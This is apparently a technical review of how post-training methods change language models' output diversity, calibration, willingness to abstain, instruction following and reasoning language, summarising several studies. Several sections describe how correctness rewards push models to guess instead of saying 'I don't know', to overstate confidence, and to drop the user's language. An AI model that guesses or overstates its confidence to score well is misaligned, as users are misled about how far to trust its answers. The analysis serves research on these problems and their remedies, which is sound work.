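A score of 0 means that all the answers have the same meaning. Karouzos and colleagues removed the Think models' reasoning before scoring, so the results describe only final answers.

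### Most of the loss comes before any verifier

The table shows how much diversity each stage removed or restored, as a percentage of the base model's diversity averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Route | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Instruct figure for SFT is misleading on its own because Instruct started from a checkpoint with only 38 per cent of the base model's diversity, which further SFT raised to 62 per cent. Training on example answers therefore reduced variety in one case and raised it in the other.

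Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. They argue that the two teacher models write in similar ways, so a model that imitates them learns a narrow range, and they advise developers to collect examples from more sources. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* similarly argues that in SFT, fine-tuning data with little variety displaces the much more varied pretraining data. It also finds that the problem gets worse with scale, so larger models might lose more variety than these did. But the Instruct data also left out the reasoning and added examples of calling software functions. No version changes only the number of teachers, so the effect of using just two remains a plausible guess.

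DPO removed 23 points of diversity from Instruct and 4 from Think. Think had less diversity left before DPO, but its proportional loss was also smaller, at about 11 per cent compared with 37 per cent for Instruct. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that when a model's answers are already alike, the preferred and rejected answers in a pair are too similar for DPO to separate them much.

The reinforcement learning stage had a small effect on diversity on average, but a large one on Instruct's answers to GSM8K. Accuracy rose from 77 to 80 per cent, while the diversity score among correct answers fell from 0.137 to 0.074. This is the clearest case in the Olmo 3 results of reinforcement learning narrowing the range of correct solutions. The same stage barely changed Think's diversity on GSM8K, which had already fallen to 0.05.

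Reasoning before answering might make a model converge on one answer. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues gave the Think models an empty reasoning block, which forced them to answer immediately. On GSM8K, accuracy fell from 93 to 75 per cent, but diversity did not change.

They conclude that suppressing the reasoning does not restore diversity on any task, but in their results the diversity of summaries of CNN and Daily Mail news articles rose from 0.091 to 0.220. The share of summaries that a model judge preferred to the reference fell from 98 to 50 per cent, so much of the recovered diversity may have come from bad summaries.

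### Direct reinforcement learning keeps variety but teaches little

RL-Zero's 93 per cent looks like strong evidence that verifiers do little harm to diversity. The table shows the four original versions alongside the base model and the two finished models. IFEval tests whether an answer follows explicit instructions, such as a required length or format.

| Model | Diversity kept | GSM8K accuracy | IFEval accuracy |
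|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 100% | 56% | 45% |
| RL-Zero, mathematics | 95% | 61% | 48% |
| RL-Zero, code | 88% | 58% | 47% |
| RL-Zero, precise instructions | 99% | 50% | 60% |
| RL-Zero, general | 87% | 61% | 47% |
| Think | 38% | 93% | 79% |
| Instruct | 34% | 80% | 82% |

The base model scores 56 per cent on GSM8K, and the RL-Zero models score between 50 and 61 per cent. Even the version trained with a mathematics reward gained only five points. A model that has barely changed will keep most of its variety whatever the reward, so the 93 per cent is weak evidence of how a verifier would affect variety in a training run where the model learned as much as Think did.

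Karouzos and colleagues rank the rewards by how much diversity they preserve, with instruction checks first, then mathematics, then code, and argue that a more specific reward narrows the answers more. However, the 99 per cent for instruction checks depends heavily on CRUXEval, a test in which the model predicts what a short program will output. The instruction-trained model's diversity on this test was twice the base model's, 0.491 against 0.239, but each question has one correct output, so the extra variety has no obvious value. Without CRUXEval, the instruction-trained model keeps 93 per cent, slightly less than the mathematics model's 95.

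The general version is also a problem for the ranking because, over all 15 tasks, it kept slightly less of the base model's diversity than the code version did. As evidence that pass/fail tests narrow answers more than general rewards do, Karouzos and colleagues cite the three coding tasks, where the general version kept all of the base model's diversity and the code version kept 90 per cent.

The later code model doesn't fit either. It trained for more steps than the original code model, yet it kept 94 per cent of the base model's diversity on the eight tasks outside mathematics, factual questions and code, compared with 85 per cent for the original. According to Ettinger and colleagues, the 3.1 release also corrected the loss calculation and raised the limit on answer length from 12,000 to 16,000 tokens. If such changes can move the result by nine points, a seven-point gap between mathematics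 and code rewards is weak evidence about the rewards themselves.

The results on individual tasks are more informative than the ranking. The instruction-trained model gained 15 points on IFEval, and its correct answers there became slightly more varied than the base model's. In this case, training with a verifier improved the model without narrowing the answers the verifier scores. On Alpaca, a set of ordinary requests, the same model lost 45 per cent of its diversity, and a model judge preferred its answers to the base model's only a third of the time. The general version lost even more diversity on Alpaca but won 77 per cent of its comparisons.

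### Separating fewer errors from fewer solutions

To find out how much of the lost variety consisted of mistakes, Karouzos and colleagues took six tasks with checkable answers and calculated one score from all 16 answers, D_a, and another from the correct ones only, D_c. Any part of the fall that also appears among correct answers is what they call genuine narrowing:

$$\text{genuine share} = \frac{D_c^{\text{base}} - D_c^{\text{trained}}}{D_a^{\text{base}} - D_a^{\text{trained}}}$$

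On GSM8K, for example, diversity fell by 0.094 among all answers and by 0.061 among correct answers between the base model and the finished Instruct model. About 65 per cent of the fall was therefore narrowing among correct answers, and the rest came from removing wrong ones. The table gives the formula's results for all six tasks, based on the published scores. In MBPP and HumanEval, the model writes short Python programs, which are then run against tests.

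| Task | Base, all | Base, correct | Instruct, all | Instruct, correct | Genuine share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.154 | 0.155 | 91% |
| MATH, algebra | 0.146 | 0.119 | 0.057 | 0.057 | 70% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 | 0.135 | 0.078 | 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP | 0.291 | 0.196 | 0.069 | 0.058 | 62% |
| MATH, geometry | 0.198 | 0.145 | 0.101 | 0.087 | 60% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 | 0.123 | 0.093 | 0.091 | 10% |

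Karouzos and colleagues print similar percentages for most tasks: 83% for IFEval, 57% to 64% for mathematics and less than 10% for HumanEval. For MBPP they give 38%, which doesn't follow from their scores. It equals the share that came from removing errors, so they may have swapped the two shares.

The split depends on how much variety the base model's mistakes contributed. An answer that breaks an IFEval rule, by using capital letters for instance, can have the same content as one that obeys it. Removing such answers changes variety very little, so almost all of the fall in variety must come from the answers that pass. On HumanEval, most of the base model's programs failed, in many different ways, while the few that worked were already alike. Mathematics lies in between because a wrong solution often shares most of its wording with a correct one.

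A second measure, which compares the structure of working programs, shows the same contrast between the two coding tasks, staying at 0.59 on HumanEval but falling from 0.93 to 0.69 on MBPP. The HumanEval result is still uncertain, because Karouzos and colleagues report the base model's success rate as 1.6 per cent in one table and 18 per cent in another. The score for correct answers also requires at least two correct answers per problem. The base model reaches two on fewer problems than Instruct does, and probably on easier ones, so the two models are scored on different sets of problems.

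The later code model's success rate on HumanEval was 66.5 per cent, up from 1.6 per cent for the base model. Its overall diversity was slightly above the base model's, but the diversity score for its correct programs fell from 0.123 to 0.071, a narrowing not visible in overall diversity. The model improved by less than two points on MBPP, so much of the HumanEval gain may have come from learning to present programs in a form the tests could run.

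Variety among answers helps with majority voting, where a user takes the most common of several answers. With 16 answers per question on GSM8K, the base model's accuracy rises from 56 to 80 per cent and the RL-Zero models gain 22 to 26 points. The Think model gains 0.4 points, partly because it has little room to improve. Its accuracy with one answer is still higher than that of any RL-Zero model with 16.

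A fairer test compares models of equal accuracy. On algebra, the RL-Zero mathematics model and the Think model without its reasoning both answer about 49 per cent of problems correctly. The RL-Zero model's correct answers are about twice as varied, and voting raises its accuracy by 15 percentage points, compared with 7 for the Think model.

### Stories and contested questions

Stories have no answer key, so diversity lost by removing errors can't be separated from diversity lost by narrowing the range of good answers. The finished models wrote better but more uniform stories than the base model. The RL-Zero models kept almost all of the base model's diversity and won about half their comparisons with it, as expected, since they had no reward for writing.

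The finished models' stories still contradicted one another about as often as the base model's did, according to a network trained to recognise contradiction. Karouzos and colleagues take this to mean that the plots still differ. However, *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* finds that stories also converge in emotional arc and type of opening, even after training designed to preserve diversity, and that the usual measures of wording and meaning capture only surface diversity.

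PRISM tests models on contested topics, where training might impose a single view. The finished Think and Instruct models each lost 78 per cent of their diversity, while RL-Zero kept 95 per cent. SFT accounted for 75 points of the loss in Think and 65 in Instruct, and reinforcement learning changed the figure by about one point in each.

A score above 1 on the contradiction measure means that answers contradict each other more than they imply each other. The base model scored 1.09, Think 1.04 and Instruct 0.95. Think's contradictions could be different opinions or mere inconsistency, and Karouzos and colleagues can't tell which. The diversity score doesn't identify lost opinions either, because a model that fairly set out both sides of a dispute 16 times would look as uniform as one that gave the same side every time.

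The harm is clearer on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions about common misconceptions. Think's diversity fell by 79 per cent without improving accuracy, which dropped from 10.0 to 8.6 per cent. The share of questions with at least one correct answer among 16 also fell, from 28.5 to 19.3 per cent.

### Why these results don't isolate the reward

The four RL-Zero versions share a base model, but each reward is used with its own set of prompts. A model trained on code may change because its reward comes from unit tests, or because it spent the whole run writing code. To separate these effects, developers would have to apply different rewards to the same prompts.

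Olmo 3 also has no preference-based counterpart to RL-Zero. It uses preferences only in DPO, which comes after SFT has removed much of the variety and before training with verifiers. In the Instruct route, DPO removed 23 points and reinforcement learning only 5, but the order of the stages could explain some of the difference. Kirk and colleagues compared reinforcement learning from preferences with the SFT model it started from, but they had no verifier-trained model to compare it with.

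Even the final stage does not isolate the effect of programmatic checks. Ettinger and colleagues report that reinforcement learning for the 7-billion-parameter Think model used two scorers of general answer quality alongside the rewards for mathematics, code and instructions. Think's 4-point recovery could come from any of these reward signals, from the absence of a KL penalty, or from chance, since each route had only one training run.

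The results show that SFT data can affect variety more than the later reward does. They give much less support to any ranking of rewards, and no support to the idea that training a base model to Think's level of accuracy with a verifier would preserve its variety.

### Entropy under verifiers and model-based scores

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared kinds of supervision within a single training run. They used PPO at ByteDance to train models of about 25 and 150 billion parameters on a mixture of tasks. Verifiers scored some tasks, for example by running code. For others, a model judge compared each answer with a known correct one. Creative writing and role-play had no correct answer, so a reward model picked the best of several answers from the SFT model, and the judge compared the trained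 model's answer with that one.

Response entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible continuations and low when one continuation is almost certain. Entropy fell throughout training but stayed notably higher on creative writing and role-play than on mathematics, code and logic.

A story can continue in far more ways than a calculation, so its entropy would probably be higher under any reward. Entropy also measures uncertainty about the text, which can be high even when only the wording varies and the story is the same each time. Higher entropy on stories therefore doesn't show that rewards that don't depend on a correct answer preserve more variety.

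Comparing two runs is more useful because it holds the type of task fixed. In the second run, Shen and colleagues added only the new prompts on which the model had scored lowest, and trained first on code, then on mathematics, and then on the full mixture. Entropy was lower than in the ordinary run on tasks with a verifier or a known answer, and higher on the other tasks.

They argue that judges without a correct answer to compare against respond mainly to large differences between answers. Learning those differences early makes the model's writing more uniform, so removing the prompts that teach them should protect variety. But the second run also started its creative tasks later, so higher entropy on those tasks may simply reflect less practice. The same problem arises with RL-Zero.

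*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) trains separate copies of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a verifier and with a reward model on the same mathematics prompts, and another copy with the reward model on chat prompts. This design could settle more of the comparison between reward types.

| Training | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 43.6 | 20.8 |
| Verifier, mathematics prompts | 46.8 | 23.3 |
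| Reward model, mathematics prompts | 47.8 | 29.9 |
| Reward model, chat prompts | – | 35.1 |

On the mathematics test, the two rewards gave almost the same result. On AlpacaEval 2, which tests chat answers, replacing the verifier with the reward model added 6.6 points, and replacing the mathematics prompts with chat prompts added another 5.2. Changing both at once would have merged these effects. The experiment measured only the quality of answers, so equivalent figures for diversity are still missing.

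## Behaviours that a correctness check does not score

A program that compares a final number with an answer key does not score the rest of the response. Suppose a user asks a maths question in Korean and wants a reply without commas. A response in Korean with no commas gets full marks if its final number is right, but so does one that mixes Korean with English, uses commas throughout and claims complete certainty.

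The ideal result of training with a KL penalty keeps equally scored responses to a prompt in their original proportions to each other, so equal scores alone don't explain why behaviour changes. But if a behaviour affects the chance of a correct answer, the reward indirectly favours or discourages it. Training on one prompt can also change the answers to others. This can harm unrelated abilities, such as the perception skills that Phan and colleagues tested, and it can change how a model behaves on the task it is being trained on.

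### Why guessing pays

Most answer checkers give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average, so guessing scores higher on average than admitting ignorance, however small p is.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the tests developers use to compare models reward guessing. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". Under such grading, a random guess at someone's birthday scores higher on average than abstaining, because it is right about once in 365 tries. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Kalai and colleagues argue that such errors originate in pretraining and survive post-training because of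 this grading.

Their remedy is to make a wrong answer cost t/(1 − t) points, where t is a chosen confidence threshold. The average score for a guess is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if p is greater than t.

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Average score if p = 0.6 | Average score if p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
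| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

Kalai and colleagues list a penalty of 2 for the threshold of 0.75, but their formula gives 3. They want each prompt to state the threshold, so that a single model can do best at every threshold by answering only when its confidence exceeds the stated one. If the penalty is hidden, its size determines whether a cautious model outscores one that guesses more often.

The same arithmetic applies when the score is a training reward. Suppose a GRPO group of eight answers has two correct answers, five wrong ones and one "I don't know". With a pass/fail reward, the advantages are +1.73 for each correct answer and −0.58 for each of the others, so training discourages "I don't know" as strongly as a wrong answer. If a wrong answer scores −3 instead of 0, the advantages become +1.46 for each correct answer, +0.90 for "I don't know" and −0.76 for each wrong answer.

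GRPO learns nothing from a question when every answer scores 0, so it directly discourages "I don't know" only on questions that the model sometimes gets right. If the model also becomes less cautious on questions it can never answer, that change must generalize from training on the questions it sometimes gets right.

Developers can also reward the model for admitting that it doesn't know, instead of penalising wrong answers. Giving "I don't know" t points and a wrong answer 0 sets the same threshold, and the advantages are identical because GRPO rescales the scores within each group. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested rewards of this kind and reports that a moderate reward for abstaining can significantly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

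Either version needs a program to detect admissions of ignorance, which is easy when the admission is a fixed phrase and harder when it is a hedged paragraph. Either version also increases the effect of mistakes in the answer key. At a threshold of 0.75, a correct answer that the checker rejects gets −3 points instead of 1.

### Questions that have no answer

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how training on a correctness reward affects a model's willingness to refuse. They used PPO to train four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition problems. Every question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. They tested the models on unanswerable questions, such as a problem about an average with a key number missing.

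All four models refused less often after training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on UMWP, a set of unanswerable word problems, fell from 30 per cent to 8 per cent. Ordinary training included no deliberately unanswerable questions, so the models probably learned to refuse less from answerable ones, where refusing is never rewarded. Their refusal rates were already low before training, however, averaging between about 0 and 20 per cent across the three sets of unanswerable questions.

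Shi and colleagues then replaced 10 per cent of the training problems with unanswerable versions. The model earned 1 point for refusing an unanswerable problem or solving an ordinary one, and 0 otherwise. Each cell of the table shows the percentage after ordinary training, followed by the percentage after training on the mixture. AMC 2023 is a set of 40 competition problems.

| Model | Refusals, word problems | Refusals, factual questions | Accuracy, GSM8K | Accuracy, AMC 2023 |
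|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 81 | 1 → 94 | 90 → 88 | 55 → 47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 → 85 | 9 → 99 | 90 → 85 | 57 → 50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 → 79 | 1 → 70 | 83 → 79 | 15 → 12 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 4 | 16 → 35 | 80 → 80 | 57 → 47 |

The three larger models learned to refuse, and the habit carried over from mathematics to factual questions. Shi and colleagues take this as a sign that the models reason about the limits of their knowledge. But a model that refuses 99 per cent of unanswerable factual questions may have become reluctant to answer anything outside mathematics. The results can't rule this out because all the answerable test questions were in mathematics.

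The reward also encourages a model to give up on hard problems that have answers. If the model can't tell which problems are unanswerable, a share u of them are, and it solves the others with probability p, then refusing scores u points on average and answering scores (1 − u)p. Refusing therefore scores higher whenever p is below u/(1 − u). That limit is 11 per cent when 10 per cent of the problems are unanswerable, and 43 per cent when 30 per cent are. When half are unanswerable, refusing always scores at least as well on average as answering.

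The results with higher shares of unanswerable problems fit this. When half the training problems were unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B averaged about 45 per cent accuracy on answerable problems, compared with 55 per cent after ordinary training, and Llama averaged 25 per cent, compared with 36 per cent. The models also had half as many solvable problems to train on, which could explain part of the loss.

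This repair requires developers to know which questions are unanswerable. Shi and colleagues had o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, remove or blur information in existing problems, and two of the researchers checked samples by hand. About 87 per cent of the changes were valid. For the rest, the reward could teach the model being trained to refuse a question that it might have solved.

### Rewarding an honest estimate of confidence

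Refusing is a crude way to express doubt, since a user may prefer an answer with a warning that it is only 60 per cent likely to be right. If a model is calibrated, 60 per cent of the answers it gives with 60 per cent confidence are correct.

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out that a correctness reward has no term that lowers a model's confidence in a wrong answer. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) tracked the effect on Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model, during GRPO training. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and a measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Accuracy also rose, but not enough to justify the extra confidence.

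Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added confidence to the reward. In their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model gives an answer and then a number q between 0 and 1 for how likely the answer is to be right. The reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard way to grade weather forecasts.

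Suppose an answer has a 60 per cent chance of being right. With q at 0.6, the model earns 0.84 if it is right and −0.36 if it is wrong, for an average of 0.36. Claiming certainty earns 1 or −1, for an average of only 0.2. In general, a model with probability p of being right does best by setting q to p, and its average reward is then

$$p - p(1-p) = p^2$$

This grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer that is most likely to be right.

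The first term is essential. With the Brier score alone, a model could give a deliberately wrong answer, state zero confidence and lose nothing, while an honest answer with a 60 per cent chance of being correct would lose 0.24 on average. The scoring rule also matters, because if a logarithmic penalty replaces the squared one, an honest answer with a 50 per cent chance gains an average of 0.5 for correctness but loses 0.69 for uncertainty, so the deliberately wrong answer again scores higher.

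Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose answers require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often have reason to be uncertain. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between confidence and accuracy when answers are sorted into ten groups by confidence. The last two columns are averages over six other datasets.

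| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Other accuracy | Other calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR nearly eliminated calibration error on the training task while lowering accuracy by about one point. On other tasks, it halved the base model's calibration error, but confidence and accuracy still differed by 21 points on average, which is too much for a user to rely on the model's confidence.

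Damani and colleagues conclude that ordinary reinforcement learning harms calibration. Their results support this on every task except HotpotQA, where calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.37. After training, the model seems to have expressed near certainty in almost every answer. A model that always does this has a calibration error about equal to its error rate, which here is 37 per cent. This model's stated confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Its calibration improved only because more of its answers were right.

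The comparison is also somewhat unfair because the model trained on correctness alone had not been trained to state its confidence. Asking it to analyse its uncertainty first reduced its error on HotpotQA only to 0.34. The RLCR model's error was 0.09 even without this analysis, so most of the gain came from training with the new reward. A developer could also keep the original reward and train a second network to predict whether each answer is right. That network's error was close to RLCR's, at 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 elsewhere, but this approach requires two large models for every answer.

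In a second experiment, on mathematics, RLCR was 0.2 points less accurate than correctness-only training but reduced calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* found that existing calibration methods reduced the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, so the loss of accuracy may not be as small for every model as it was in Damani's experiments.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) identifies another weakness of RLCR, which is that the model learns only from the confidence values it happens to state. If all eight answers in a group state 95 per cent, the reward takes only two values, one for right answers and one for wrong ones. GRPO then rescales these rewards into the same advantages that a pass/fail reward would give, so the model is not trained towards a more accurate confidence value. RLCR also needs to know whether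 each answer is correct, so it can train confidence in a president's name but not in the quality of a poem.

### Instructions about the form of an answer

Users often add instructions unrelated to whether an answer is right, such as a word limit or a required closing phrase. Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, built the MathIF test to check whether reasoning models still follow them. It has 420 mathematics problems, from school level to hard competitions, each with one to three instructions that a program can check. Qwen3-14B did best of the 23 reasoning models they tested, following all the instructions in 50.7 per cent of its responses.

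That figure alone doesn't show that reasoning training caused the problem, so Fu and colleagues trained four Qwen models and tested them before and after. The table shows the model with the largest drop, Qwen2.5-7B. SFT used worked solutions from QwQ-32B, and reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers.

| Training | Followed all instructions | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 16.0% | 13.6% |
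| SFT | 7.9% | 23.1% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 32.8% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 10.5% | 28.4% |

Imitating worked solutions through SFT harmed instruction following more than the correctness reward did, and reinforcement learning after SFT made almost no further difference. In the other three models, reinforcement learning alone lowered instruction-following scores by 0.5 to 1.9 points, or two to eight of the 420 prompts, which could easily be chance. The base models were also already poor at following instructions. The RL-Zero version of Olmo 3 trained with a mathematics reward improved slightly on IFEval. These results are only weak evidence that a correctness reward by itself makes models worse at following instructions.

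The evidence about reasoning length is more suggestive. Fu and colleagues gave a small reasoning model further reinforcement learning with different limits on response length. With a limit of about 1,000 tokens, the model followed all instructions 19.0 per cent of the time and averaged 28.7 per cent on mathematics. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, the figures were 14.3 and 39.8 per cent. The researchers suggest that long reasoning puts too much text between the instruction and the final answer.

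To test this, they repeated the instruction at the end of the reasoning. Without any new training, Qwen3-32B then followed all instructions in 59 per cent of its responses, up from 44 per cent. The model could already follow many of the instructions it had not been following. But its accuracy on the problems fell from 70 to 64 per cent, and two smaller models lost 9 and 22 points.

Developers can also reward a model directly for following instructions if a program can check the result, as in the RL-Zero version of Olmo 3 that was trained on precise instructions. Code can count words or look for commas, but checking whether a response explains something in a way that suits a child requires a judge that can assess style.

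### The language of the reasoning

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a well-known side effect of training on correctness. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero directly from a base model, without SFT. Programs checked its answers to mathematics, coding and logic problems, and the model earned a further reward for putting its reasoning between the required tags. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English. DeepSeek suggests that it mixed them because the base model's training text was mostly in these two languages.

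A correctness reward can also push a model to stop reasoning in the user's language. Suppose a model is asked questions in Korean and reasons in Korean 90 per cent of the time and in English the rest. It is right 30 per cent of the time when it reasons in Korean and 60 per cent when it reasons in English, so its overall accuracy is 33 per cent. Unless training quickly improves its reasoning in Korean, the easiest way to increase its reward is to switch entirely to English, which would raise accuracy to 60 per cent.

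A correctness check does not score the language of a response. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) used GRPO to train a model on Korean versions of school arithmetic problems, and after training only 0.3 per cent of the words in its responses were Korean. In *Think Natively* (2025), a small model trained without a reward for language became more accurate but answered every question in English.

DeepSeek's correction for the later model, DeepSeek-R1, was to add a reward for language consistency:

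$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the reasoning}}$$

In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, the language-consistency reward left mathematics performance about the same and slightly reduced coding performance. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people find the reasoning easier to read. The size of the loss depends on the reward's weight. If a correct answer and perfect consistency are each worth 1 point, a correct solution entirely in the wrong language scores the same as an incorrect solution entirely in the target language.

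The correction also works only for the languages that developers include. DeepSeek optimised R1 for Chinese and English, and warns that it may reason and respond in English when a user writes in another language. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs (2026)* found a similar pattern in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's answers. The model kept to the language of the question in English and Chinese, but often did not in Arabic, Bengali, French, Swahili and Telugu.

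In *Cross-lingual Collapse*, three ways of encouraging the model to use Korean raised Korean's share of the words to between 82 and 88 per cent. One gave a bonus of 0.5 if a response was mostly in Korean and long enough. Without the length condition, the model could have earned the bonus with a few words of Korean and no reasoning. The program that checked the language identified it by its script, which works for Korean and English. Spanish and English share an alphabet, so a reward for reasoning in Spanish would need a program that can recognise words.

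## Whether narrow training damages abilities outside the training task

Because a language model uses the same parameters for every task, training on mathematics can also affect how it writes emails or follows formatting rules. Published results seem to conflict on whether this does harm. In one experiment, a language model kept its general abilities after reinforcement learning on mathematics alone. In another, a model that also reads images became worse at a perception task after training on reasoning rewards alone.

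### The alignment tax

Developers noticed such losses before RLVR existed. The loss of abilities during post-training, such as training on human preferences, is called the "alignment tax". *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) credits the term to Bai and colleagues (2022) and to Ouyang and colleagues (2022), who introduced InstructGPT.

InstructGPT's training included a KL penalty, and according to Phan and colleagues, OpenAI also interleaved the RLHF updates with next-token training on pretraining text. PPO trains a model on answers it has just produced, which later research found protects against forgetting. OpenAI still found it worthwhile to add the pretraining text, so this protection has limits.

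### Mathematics training by imitation and by reward

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems, using either SFT or reinforcement learning. For SFT, a larger Qwen model wrote the solutions, and the researchers kept only those with correct final answers. One set included long reasoning and another had direct answers. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO with a reward for the correct answer and no KL penalty. The table shows some of the results as percentages.

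| Test | Base model | SFT, long reasoning | SFT, direct solutions | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 77.2 | 87.8 |
| GPQA (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| MC-TACO (time and order of events) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
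| HaluEval (spotting false content) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |

On IFEval, both SFT models lost about 27 points, while the model trained by reinforcement learning scored about the same as before. Long reasoning can't be the main cause, because SFT on direct solutions lowered the score just as much. Long reasoning may explain the drop on MC-TACO, where only the model trained on it got much worse.

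Some of these losses probably reflect the form of the answers. In HaluEval, a model has to tell factual content from false content, and random guessing would be right half the time. A score of 2.3 per cent therefore suggests that the scoring program usually couldn't find a verdict in the response. In another test, Huan and colleagues asked for a resignation email with its title in double angle brackets and counted the tokens whose probability rank differed from the base model's. There were 14 for the model trained by reinforcement learning and 158 for an SFT model. The 158 included many instances of "Wait" and "Hmm", which the SFT model had carried over from its way of working through mathematics problems.

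The gains need the same caution because training started from a base model. ACPBench questions are multiple choice, and guessing at random among four options would score 25 per cent. The base model scored 10.7, while all three trained models scored at least 65, so each kind of training may simply have taught the model to pick an option. The CoQA improvement may have a similar cause. The IFEval result is more convincing evidence that reinforcement learning preserved an ability, since the base model already did well on that test.

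The SFT runs also used a learning rate 50 times that of the reinforcement learning run. A higher learning rate makes each update larger, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the source of the training signal.

### The Transferability Index

To compare models that improved at mathematics by different amounts, Huan and colleagues define a Transferability Index. For each group of tests, they first calculate the average relative gain:

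$$\Delta R_g = \frac{1}{|B_g|}\sum_{b \in B_g} \frac{R_b^{\text{model}} - R_b^{\text{base}}}{R_b^{\text{base}}}$$

Here B_g is the set of tests in group g, and R_b is the score on test b. The index divides the gain in one group by the gain in mathematics:

$$\mathrm{TI}_g = 100 \times \frac{\Delta R_g}{\Delta R_{\text{math}}}$$

A positive index means that scores outside mathematics rose along with those in mathematics. For the model trained by reinforcement learning, the average relative gain was 176 per cent in mathematics and 52 per cent on the four tests that need little reasoning (IFEval, MC-TACO, HaluEval and CoQA), so the index is 29.

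The index can be misleading in two ways. First, a small gain in mathematics magnifies any loss elsewhere. SFT on direct solutions had a higher average score on the four tests than SFT on long reasoning (29.0 against 21.1), but a much worse index (−250 against −41) because it improved so little in mathematics.

Relative gains also give great weight to tests where the base model did badly. CoQA alone accounts for 88 per cent of the gain behind reinforcement learning's index of 29, and without it the index would be about 5.

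Some of the printed figures for other kinds of reasoning don't match the scores. The average for reinforcement learning is printed as 60.0, but the four scores average 51.0. The printed indices are 79.6 for reinforcement learning and 68.6 for SFT on long reasoning, whereas the formula gives about 84 and 86. By the recalculated indices, the two methods transferred to other reasoning about equally well. However, ACPBench largely determines both indices, and reinforcement learning did better across the individual tests, improving on all four. SFT on long reasoning improved on two and got worse on programming and on a test of medical knowledge.

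Huan and colleagues also calculated the index for 15 other models. All nine SFT models had a negative index on the tests that need little reasoning, while five of the six models trained by reinforcement learning had a positive one. The exception, DAPO-Qwen-32B, scored −6.8, almost the same as the SFT model LIMO at −6.7.

Seven of the nine SFT models began as instruction-tuned models, which had already learned to answer in the expected form and could lose that ability, whereas all six reinforcement learning models began as base models, which could still learn it. These different starting points bias the comparison in favour of reinforcement learning.

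One pair avoids this problem because both models started from Qwen3-14B-Base and trained on General-Reasoner data, which covers several subjects. The index was +39 after reinforcement learning but −57 after SFT, so the wider range of subjects did not prevent the SFT model's losses.

### From mathematics to other kinds of reasoning

The case against SFT is weaker when the tests require reasoning. In *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of teaching models mathematics by testing the models on eight tests of general reasoning, including logic puzzles, science questions and common sense.

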